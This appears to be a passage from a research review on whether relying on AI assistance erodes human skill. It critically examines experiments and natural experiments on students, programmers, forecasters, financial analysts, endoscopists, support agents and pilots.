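People who are studying something new can miss out on more learning if they rely on AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of AI help on learning at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a version of GPT-4 that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutor version with prompts intended to protect learning, and a control group had no AI.

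According to the abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor. On an exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to test people after AI assistance, notes in its review of the trial that the tutor version largely avoided this harm.

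The 17% difference from classmates reflects missed learning and doesn't show that anyone became worse at mathematics than before the trial. The trial is more relevant to everyday life than the fraction experiments, because the students were learning their normal curriculum over several sessions and had an exam to prepare for.

Students who used the AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. That could weaken the ratchet, since people who overestimate themselves are less likely to notice that the AI is increasingly outperforming them.

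Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar result among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software developers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library and randomly decided who could use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practise, the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later assessment without it (d = 0.738, p = 0.010) and had not finished the task significantly faster.

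The effect is nearly four times as large as in the second fraction experiment, but 52 people is a small sample. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. None of the developers knew the library beforehand, so the result again reflects missed learning rather than lost skill. It applies to newcomers who start forecasting with AI help, and much less to veteran analysts.

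### Whether the way people use help changes its effect

In several of these experiments, people who asked the AI for complete answers did worst afterwards. Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in Experiment 2 how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the unassisted problems. The 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. These differences alone don't establish that asking for answers caused the lower scores or that asking for hints is harmless.

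The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 0.89 of the problems. They scored 0.12 higher than the control group, which also practiced without help, so they must have been better or more determined to begin with, in ways that a pretest of three easy problems did not detect. The shortfall among the answer-seekers is also 0.12, so differences of this kind between people could be large enough to account for all of it.

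The same problem affects the puzzle experiment. Wu and colleagues found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of the middle phase working before they asked for help. One extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. They call this an association because participants chose when to ask.

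Experiments that randomly assign the kind of help provide stronger evidence. The clearest case is the Turkish trial, which randomly assigned students to ordinary GPT-4 or the tutor and found that only ordinary GPT-4 did substantial harm.

In an earlier puzzle experiment, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people either no AI help or one request per puzzle, which revealed the position of one object or of three. Afterwards, the three-object group did about as well as the group without AI, and the one-object group did worse, though only at p = 0.08. These results do not support the idea that fuller answers do more harm. Revealing half the solution may give people a clearer example to learn from, or the result may be due to chance.

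Frequent users did badly in that experiment too. People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who had never asked. Lighter users did no worse than their matches. Matching on starting scores makes the comparison fairer, but it can't correct for people who asked for more help because they found the puzzles harder as they went along.

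#### Telling people how they are using the AI

A preregistered experiment from August 2026 tried to change how people use AI help without restricting it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave 704 people in Britain ten fraction problems to practise on and then six to solve alone. The test problems used new numbers, so nobody could answer them from memory. A control group had no AI, while everyone else had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request.

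Some participants also received metacognitive feedback, a short note after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, but only 1 if they had requested the full answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

Access to the assistant alone did not significantly lower unassisted scores. The group with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test problems and the control group solved 65%. The data are compatible with a difference from about 11 percentage points below the control group to 5 above it. The 6-point shortfall in Liu and colleagues' second experiment lies well within that range, so the two results don't contradict each other.

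There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect here. Only 39% of the people with the plain assistant asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in the earlier experiment said they had mainly sought answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly put some people off. They had also told participants in advance that the test would measure unaided performance, which gave people a reason to practise. A forecaster who knows that her AI subscription will end might likewise keep practising without it.

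The feedback seems to have roughly halved the odds that someone would request a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. The evidence for the second effect is weak. The preregistered one-sided test gave p = 0.030, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes no effect. People who received feedback but no points solved 67% of the test problems, about the same share as people who had practised without AI.

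The points did not help. People in the points group used the assistant less overall, but 63% of their requests were still for full answers, and they solved only 58% of the test problems. This suggests that reducing AI use may not protect skill if people still hand over the problems they most need to practise. However, the points were worth no money, and a payment might have had a different effect.

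### When practice with AI improves later work

Some randomized experiments have found that people do better alone after practising with AI. The most relevant to forecasting are two preregistered experiments in *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a total of 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. This task is closer to forecasting than solving fractions is, because the novice has to weigh several uncertain signs and make a judgement.

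In the first experiment, researchers randomly gave novices AI during training, during the diagnostic task that followed, during both, or not at all. Novices who had trained with AI were more accurate in the diagnostic task than those who had trained without it, even when they did the task without AI. The gain was larger if they still had AI.

The second experiment is more like the analyst's situation because participants lost the AI's help partway through the work. Early help from the AI made novices better at diagnosing cases alone later, which is a positive skilling effect.

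He and colleagues attribute the benefit to what the AI showed. A novice looking at a scan doesn't know which features matter, so her early attempts teach her little. The AI gave a probability of cancer and could highlight the features related to it, which turned each case into a worked example. An AI that gives only the answer to a fraction problem leaves out the steps the learner needs. On this account, the page of precedents that accompanies the analyst's 70% forecast could teach her something, provided she reads it before copying the number.

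The participants were beginners, so the experiments show extra learning but not whether an expert would lose skill. The results also may not apply to general chatbots, which can take over the whole task, because the diagnostic AI had a narrow job. Novices who had trained with AI were more likely to share the same mistakes with one another than novices who used it only during the task, so a hospital that combines several opinions, or a forecasting team that averages its members' estimates, would lose some of the benefit. This did not happen in the second experiment, where early help made errors less similar once the AI was gone.

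An older study found a benefit in mathematics as well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints, in algebra or statistics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two groups with hints did not differ significantly. The hints were prepared in advance, and learners did not have a chatbot that would do the work for them.

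The positive results make it hard to argue that using AI lowers unassisted accuracy in general. In those experiments, as in the tutor version of the Turkish trial, the AI showed people something they could use on the next problem. In the experiments with the clearest harm, people could easily get a finished answer and move on.

### Nobody measured recovery

Measuring recovery requires a recovery curve, the skilling effect measured again at successive times after the AI is removed. None of these experiments is known to have produced one. In the fraction and reading experiments, the test began as soon as the AI disappeared, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Maier and colleagues also tested people straight after practice. In the puzzle experiments, only a short break separated the phases. The students in Turkey and the programmers took their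 tests after practising, but the accounts of those trials describe no later follow-up.

An effect that appears within ten minutes might disappear just as fast. If people are briefly reluctant to work without help, a few more problems could be enough to restore their effort, but if they learned less because they skipped practice, the gap should last until they do that practice. A test of three problems is too short to distinguish these explanations.

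*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a longer experiment, in which participants checked claims with an AI in sessions spread over several weeks. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined from week to week. If participants started each session as accurate as they had started the last, the decline must have worn off between sessions, which would be a kind of recovery. But their starting accuracy could also have fallen, since the finding was only that it did not detectably improve. Participants also resumed using the AI in each session, so the study can't show what happens when people go without it.

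The experiments offer a little evidence on whether lower skill increases reliance. Maier and colleagues asked participants beforehand how confident they were of doing the task without AI, and the less confident ones requested more complete answers, which is something like what the ratchet would require. But the researchers did not vary confidence or skill, so the same pattern could appear without any loop if some people were simply weak at fractions. The fraction, reading and puzzle experiments all ended with the unassisted test, so no one could respond to a poor result by going back to the AI.

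## Experiments with algorithmic advice on prediction tasks

An AI can give someone the answer to a fraction problem, but it can only offer advice on a forecasting question, because the outcome isn't known yet. The person has to decide how much weight to give that advice. Most researchers who study such advice want to know whether people predict better while they have it. Only a few of their experiments also show how well people predict without it.

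### A deliberately biased assistant that still helped

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave 991 people online six forecasting questions on 21 November 2023. Each answer was a number for the end of December, such as the closing value of a stock index or the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chat assistants, which they could consult throughout. The first was GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

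The average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. Because the control group also had an AI, these figures do not measure the benefit over working alone. Schoenegger and colleagues think people are unlikely to forecast worse with their assistants than alone, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

The biased assistant helped at least as much as the good one, which is odd because its own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions when the researchers asked both assistants directly. A single question accounts for much of this result. It asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations per second that the network's computers perform. The errors below are distances from the true value, rescaled so that they can be averaged across questions.

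| Average error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Bitcoin question alone | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| The other five questions | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is a far smaller number. The biased group's median answer was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups', and since the correct answer was also very high, that group did better. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduces error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Both assistants beat the control group with or without the question, but their ranking needs replication because Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question after seeing the data.

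One possible reason the biased assistant helped is that it gave people the right order of magnitude. Hardly anyone knows how many AI papers researchers post online in a month, so the assistant's answer, which was about four times too high, can improve on a guess that is fifty times too low. People with the biased assistant did slightly worse than the control group on the rouble's exchange rate, which is easy to look up. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that discussing the questions with a capable model made people think harder. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

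The two explanations imply different levels of accuracy once the assistant is removed. People who only got a number from it would lose the benefit, while people who had learned to think about the question more carefully might keep some of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether anyone's skill rose or fell, because everyone kept the assistant until the last question.

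The researchers also compared stronger and weaker forecasters and found that the assistants helped both about equally. This is weak evidence, because they judged skill from answers to just three short questions. In the control group, people in the top half by that measure were not significantly more accurate on the main questions than people in the bottom half (p = 0.232).

### Newer models

GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, had no internet access in this experiment, and its training data stopped in April 2023, seven months before people consulted it. Copying it was a much worse strategy than copying a good AI forecaster is now, so the experiment may understate how strongly people would rely on a current system.

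Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from the real-money prediction market Polymarket. The 77 people in the main analysis worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. People without AI averaged a Brier score of 0.147, while the AI models alone averaged 0.055. Weighting Ming's subgroups by size gives an average of about 0.136 for people with AI, hardly better than for people without it.

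Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine, who went back and forth with the model and challenged it, scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. The groups are tiny, and Ming did not assign people to them, so the scores can't show which way of working is best. The labels are also doubtful, because if the 24 had copied the AI, they should have scored about as well as it did, but their error was nearly twice as large.

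Among people without AI, those who scored higher on a test of general cognitive ability tended to forecast more accurately (a correlation of about −0.45 with the Brier score, where lower is better). Among people with AI, the correlation was only −0.10. This matters for the ratchet because, if it holds in a larger sample, an employer looking at assisted forecasts would have trouble telling which staff could manage without the AI.

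Other recent findings conflict on how much forecasters should rely on AI. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and AI models predict which of 30 Kickstarter ventures would do best. The rank correlation with actual outcomes was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human evaluators and 0.74 for the best model, and combining people with AI did not beat that model. Forecasters who learned this would have good reason to rely entirely on AI.

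*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) found that managers who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price became overconfident and less accurate than before, while managers who talked to their peers improved. Nearly 300 managers took part, but they all forecast the same share price. ChatGPT made its users more optimistic, so a jump in Nvidia's shares could have reversed the result.

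### Predictions made just before the advice

Researchers can measure unassisted accuracy without taking the aid away by asking people for their own prediction first. Noti and Chen (2022) did this with 1,096 people online in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated in steps of 10% how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again. The researchers already knew what had happened.

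After each first prediction, some people saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

- No advice.
- Constant advice, after every prediction.
- Random advice, after about a quarter of predictions.
- Selective advice, when a second algorithm judged that the estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's prediction. This happened 37% of the time.
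- Perfectly timed advice, exactly when the estimate was closer to what had actually happened.

The table shows how often people's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, and their average reliance on advice when they saw it.

| Group | First predictions at least as accurate as the algorithm's | Reliance on advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.5% | – |
| Random | 56.8% | 0.77 |
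| Constant | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| Perfectly timed | 60.6% | 0.79 |
| Selective | 62.5% | 0.81 |

All four groups with advice did better than the group without it, but this is not clear evidence of learning. A first prediction that equals the algorithm's estimate counts as "at least as accurate", so people could score better by guessing what the algorithm was about to tell them, even when the algorithm was wrong.

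Comparing first predictions with what the defendants did avoids this problem and shows much weaker gains. Only the selective and perfectly timed groups beat the group without advice on both of the scores that Noti and Chen used. But the perfectly timed advice in effect revealed the outcome, which no forecaster could know in advance. If someone predicted 40% and the system then advised 20%, the system's estimate must have been closer to the truth, so the defendant had not broken the terms of release. The selective group's improvement is therefore more relevant to forecasting.

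Effort could explain some of the selective group's advantage. Its members usually couldn't revise their first predictions, so they may have tried harder on them than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate afterwards. But the random group had even fewer chances to revise, and its first predictions were not reliably better than those of people without advice. The selective group therefore seems likely to have learned something from being shown advice mainly when their own predictions were poor.

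These results are not evidence about the loss of an existing skill, because the people without advice had little skill to lose. Their average Brier score was 0.281, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

#### Learning to imitate the algorithm

People who always saw the algorithm's estimate started to produce similar numbers themselves. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and the constant-advice group chose zero in only 2.17% of its first predictions, compared with 11.0% of first predictions in the selective group and 10.5% of predictions by people without advice. The distribution of the constant-advice group's first predictions was also the closest to the algorithm's.

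Noti and Chen worry that this imitation made people lose one of their strengths, because people's predictions of zero were more accurate than their other predictions. However, these may have been the easiest cases. Showing that people should have kept predicting zero requires a comparison with what they would otherwise have predicted for the same defendants. By the Brier score, predicting zero scores better than predicting 10% only if fewer than 5% of those defendants break their terms, and in the full dataset 29.8% did. Unless people were extremely good at spotting safe defendants, their predictions may have improved when they stopped predicting zero.

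What people learn by imitating an algorithm may persist after the algorithm is gone. An analyst who has read thousands of AI forecasts might pick up the habit of starting from base rates and so forecast better alone. Or she might learn only the AI's typical numbers, without learning when each one is appropriate. This may have happened to the constant-advice group, since its predictions came to resemble the algorithm's overall without becoming reliably more accurate.

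A person who successfully imitates an AI also learns to make its errors, so she has less to add to its forecasts, even if her own accuracy has not fallen. An experiment on the ratchet that recorded only unassisted accuracy would not detect this.

The reliance figures do not fit the ratchet especially well. People who saw advice every time gave it a weight of 0.32, less than half what the other groups gave it. Within the random group, too, people who saw advice more often gave it less weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to constant advice and begin to discount it.

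The evidence for a scarcity effect isn't conclusive. The selective and perfectly timed systems flagged people's predictions as likely to have a high error, which is a strong prompt to change them. The random system gave no advice whenever a person's prediction already matched the algorithm's, so people who tended to agree with the algorithm saw less advice. That agreement might explain their greater trust in it.

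#### How the measurement preserves practice

Asking for a first prediction every time is useful for testing the ratchet because it gives a continuous record of unassisted accuracy. Comparing the first prediction with the final one also shows how much the person relied on the advice for that question. But this design forces people to keep practising, so they can't stop making first guesses, as the analyst in the earlier example did after a few months.

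In Meng and Chen's Bayesian rule, relying on AI harms skill only by replacing practice. Someone who seriously attempts every question before seeing the AI's answer gets full practice, however much weight she then gives that answer, so the rule predicts no skill loss. If an experiment that requires these first attempts finds no loss, AI could still cause it in ordinary use, and making a first guess might be a good way to prevent it.

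People's first predictions can also understate their skill, because they have less reason to think hard when they know the algorithm's answer is coming.

### Who benefits depends on what they believe about themselves

The ratchet requires a person to notice that the AI is better than she is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied how people's beliefs about their own ability affect what they gain from an AI. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The AI was as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone.

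The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of about 65%. It helped people of low ability more. Among people of equal ability, it helped more if they were well calibrated, which in this experiment means that their average confidence matched how often they were right. A one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration raised the benefit by 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average gain. People who had low ability and were aware of it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

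Caplin and colleagues found that nearly 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and that 68% of those with AI would have done better by following its estimate every time. Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people did worse mainly on those where it was wrong. The researchers measured calibration but did not try to change it, so this is an association.

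This suggests that many people begin by relying on AI too little, which makes the ratchet less likely to start. Overconfident forecasters, like the Turkish students who overestimated their learning, are also less likely to notice a widening gap. The loop is more likely to affect people who judge their own skill accurately and notice when it declines. The most vulnerable may be those who lose confidence faster than they lose skill, because they will follow the AI even when it is wrong.

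Caplin and colleagues could also have used their design to look for a skilling effect. They divided the photographs into eight blocks of 20 and showed the AI's estimates in the second, third, fifth and eighth. The other four blocks were unassisted for everyone, and three of them came after at least some participants had used the AI. Comparing the two groups on those three blocks would show whether half an hour with an AI changes how well people judge alone. Instead, the main analysis pools all four unassisted blocks to measure each person's baseline ability, which assumes there was no such effect. Participants also got no feedback on their answers, so they could learn only from the AI's estimates.

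### Nine weeks of flight planning

The experiments so far each measured the effects of advice over a short period. An older study followed people for nine weeks and then removed an aid. In that study, described in a 2018 thesis at Iowa State University, Volz trained 59 students to use an E6-B, a hand-held device that pilots use to calculate headings, distances and fuel. Volz, Yang and colleagues had already published the experiment in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (2016).

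The students had to pass a practice test without errors before they began. They then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 of them finished. One group used the manual device every time. A second alternated between the device and a tablet version that did the calculations. A third, the automation group, used the device in the first session, the tablet in the next three, and the device in the last.

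| Share correct | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual every time | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Alternating | 0.75 | 0.90 (tablet) | 0.45 | 0.95 (tablet) | 0.47 |
| Automation | 0.78 | 0.95 (tablet) | 0.97 (tablet) | 0.97 (tablet) | 0.37 |

The automation group's score fell by 0.40 between the first and last sessions, significantly more than the manual group's fall of 0.20 (p = 0.045). (The thesis gives the automation group's first score as 0.95 in one passage, but only 0.78 fits the reported fall.) The fraction and school experiments lack this kind of before-and-after evidence.

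Volz's evidence is too weak to justify the conclusion that the results fully support the prediction of greater skill loss with automation. In the last session, when everyone used the manual device, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The skilling effect for the automation group is −0.13, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.33 to +0.07. The groups differed more clearly in effort. The automation group took about 10 minutes, compared with about 7 for the manual group, and rated the work about twice as demanding.

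The manual group practised every time but also lost a lot of accuracy, almost all of it in the first two weeks. The students had only just learned the task and never found out which answers were wrong, so they may have been practising mistakes. Across the groups, students' scores on first returning to the device follow a plausible forgetting curve, at 0.53 after two weeks away, 0.45 after four and 0.37 after eight.

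Disuse could therefore explain the whole decline. The experiment had no group that used neither the device nor the tablet, so it can't show whether using an aid is worse than doing nothing. This matters little for Meng and Chen's Bayesian rule, but more for the idea from the fraction experiments that an aid also makes people less willing to work things out for themselves.

Flight planning is also very different from forecasting. Each problem had a correct answer that the students could calculate, and the tablet gave it if they entered the right numbers. Skill at following a procedure may fade faster or slower than skill at weighing uncertain evidence.

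### Repeated forecasting, removal and follow-up

None of the studies reported here combines forecasting over several sessions, removal of the aid and a later follow-up. Schoenegger and colleagues and Ming used real forecasting questions but never took the AI away. Noti and Chen, like Caplin and colleagues, collected dozens of unassisted predictions from each person, but each experiment took place in a single sitting of about half an hour or less. Volz spread the work over weeks but removed the aid only for the final session. A sixth session on the manual device, with feedback on the answers, could have shown whether the automation group was catching up.

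## Professionals who lost or worked without an aid

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT across Italy for four weeks in spring 2023, and some of the people who lost access forecast for a living. Natural experiments like this lack the random assignment of a laboratory study, but they involve people doing their own jobs.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT on 31 March, after the authority found that the company had broken privacy law, and restored the service on 28 April. Hardly anyone expected the ban, so users had no time to prepare. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used the ban to study financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. Their sample had 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms. About a third seemed to work in Italy, judging by the country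 codes of their office phone numbers. The others covered the same firms from abroad, where ChatGPT still worked. Comparing the two groups on the same firm in the same month removes any effect the ban had on the firm itself.

During the ban, the group in Italy became 10.9% less likely than the group abroad to issue any forecast for a given firm in a month. It also issued 0.14 fewer forecasts per analyst, a small difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Cutting analysts off completely might have had a larger effect, since some could get around the ban with a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

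The 2023 working paper counts analysts' forecasts but does not test whether they got worse. The version later published in a journal, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that the ban reduced forecast accuracy. Its abstract does not report the size of this effect or whether it changed from week to week.

An analyst who loses a useful tool will forecast worse even if her own ability hasn't changed. Suppose she scores 0.20 alone and 0.16 with AI, where lower scores are better. A score of 0.20 during a ban would match her unassisted level, but at 0.23 she might have lost skill. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs her score from before she adopted the AI. The working paper instead compares the ban with January to March 2023, when analysts already had ChatGPT, so a return to their old unassisted level would look like a loss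 of skill.

They also had little time to lose any skill, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about 17 weeks before the ban. Under the Bayesian rule, with the illustrative forgetting rate of 2% a week, an analyst who gave the AI a weight of 0.1 from its first day would have lost about 3% of her precision by the time of the ban.

Other findings also fit the loss of a tool. The published article reports that the ban made analysts rely more on industry-specific information, as one would expect if they had less help reading each company's documents. The drop in forecasts was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. This fits the ratchet, but it also fits the simpler explanation that heavier users lost more help. *AI-powered Analysts*, a study of brokerage firms, found that analysts at firms with greater AI integration forecast earnings more accurately,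 partly because AI reduced the effects of decision fatigue and optimism. The fatigue can return within hours if an analyst loses such a tool.

Meng and Chen cite the ban study as causal evidence in finance when they discuss cognitive dependency. The study is good causal evidence that analysts found ChatGPT useful, but it does not show that using ChatGPT had made them worse at forecasting alone.

When people lose an AI tool and their output recovers, they haven't necessarily learned to work without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The output of those in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Two days is too short to relearn programming, and searches for ways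 around the ban rose at the same time, so many of them had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

The collapse may not be reliable. With data on over 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ChatGPT ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Using ChatGPT's early answers may have taken beginners more time than it saved. If so, removing ChatGPT would help them whether or not they had lost any skill.

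### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that the ban study lacks. It followed 19 endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Near the end of 2021, their four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The date of an examination then determined whether the system was on, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

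The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Neither set of examinations used AI, so its absence cannot explain the difference.

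Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. A real drop would therefore mean that they had fallen below their own earlier level, not that they had failed to learn the skill in the first place.

#### Whether the drop is real

Critics of the study point out that the patients in the two periods differed. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, but more of the later patients were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level, compared with about 0.73 before adjustment, so these two differences do not explain the drop.

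Differences in why patients came for an examination are harder to rule out. The researchers did not know the reason for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. The share who came after a positive test for blood in the stool, which can be a sign of a growth, fell from 2.6% to 1.7%. That change is too small to matter much, but there could be larger changes among the patients whose reasons are unknown.

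The other main objection is that two of the study's secondary outcomes, adenomas and advanced adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that this is difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. These results are weaker evidence against skill loss than they look. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportional fall as in the detection rate. This fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the counts vary a lot between patients. Advanced adenomas barely changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

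The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. No centre without AI provided data for the same months, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have lowered the detection rate. Margondai and colleagues add that the study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Doctors who were busier that winter might have hurried and found less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. It found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

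#### Lost skill or a change of habit

Even if the AI caused the drop, it may not have eroded the doctors' skill in the way the ratchet requires. After the AI arrived, they still did nearly half of the sampled examinations without it. A fall of a fifth in three months is very fast for people with decades of experience who practised throughout.

A change in how the doctors searched would explain the speed better. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which AI assistance reduced how far endoscopists' eyes travelled over the bowel wall. They worry that doctors look for the AI's markings instead of growths. In another letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals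 fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

A habit of waiting for the AI's markings would probably wear off faster than a weakened ability would return. But the doctors kept using the AI on other days, so the study has no recovery data that could distinguish the two. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the ratchet would be much easier to escape if the cause was a habit.

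In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials with careful control conditions. They also point out that if the same doctors work both with and without AI in a trial, deskilling would lower the unaided results and exaggerate the benefit of the AI. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials estimated that benefit at 8.1 percentage points. A 6-point drop in the unaided results would account for most of it, although nobody has shown that such a drop occurred in those trials.

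*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that addresses the same question, cites recent real-world studies that cast doubt on the promising results of early AI trials. If the AI adds little, doctors have less reason to depend on it. An editorial on later work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a reassuring signal. The later evidence is mixed, so the Polish result still needs replication.

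### Support agents and pilots

Customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied agents at a software company whose AI suggested replies during chats with customers. When the system failed and agents had to answer alone, those who had worked with the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger among those who had used it for longer.

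Like the colonoscopy study, this study compares people's unassisted work with their own earlier level, but the result is the opposite. One likely reason is that agents could learn from the suggestions. The AI had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, and agents would otherwise have taken months to discover them. The markings on a colonoscopy screen, by contrast, show a doctor where to look but not how to search.

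The gains went mostly to newer and less skilled agents, while the best agents benefited little from the AI and the quality of their work slipped slightly. The outage result is therefore better evidence about newcomers than about veteran forecasters. Speed is also a more natural measure of success in customer support than in forecasting, and outages are too short to show what happens to people who lose an aid permanently.

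Meng and Chen's main evidence on experts who use automation comes from aviation. They write that skill decays exponentially with disuse, and cite a simulator study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014) as confirming this pattern in automated settings. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation had left the pilots' manual skills largely intact but degraded the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do.

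This is bad news for forecasters, whose work consists almost entirely of the second kind of skill. However, the simulator test of working pilots offers little support for an exponential curve, because it didn't measure the same skill after several different periods of disuse, which is necessary to establish the shape of a decline. It also doesn't provide the atrophy rate of 0.02 that Meng and Chen use in their simulation. Their model gives each person a single skill level that declines at one rate, while the pilots kept some skills and lost others.

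The pilots' minds also wandered more when automation was flying the plane, so some of their trouble may have come from inattention, which a pilot could correct straight away. The finding that manual skills survive is also disputed. In their reply about colonoscopy, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a different aviation study as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

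### Word counts and surveys

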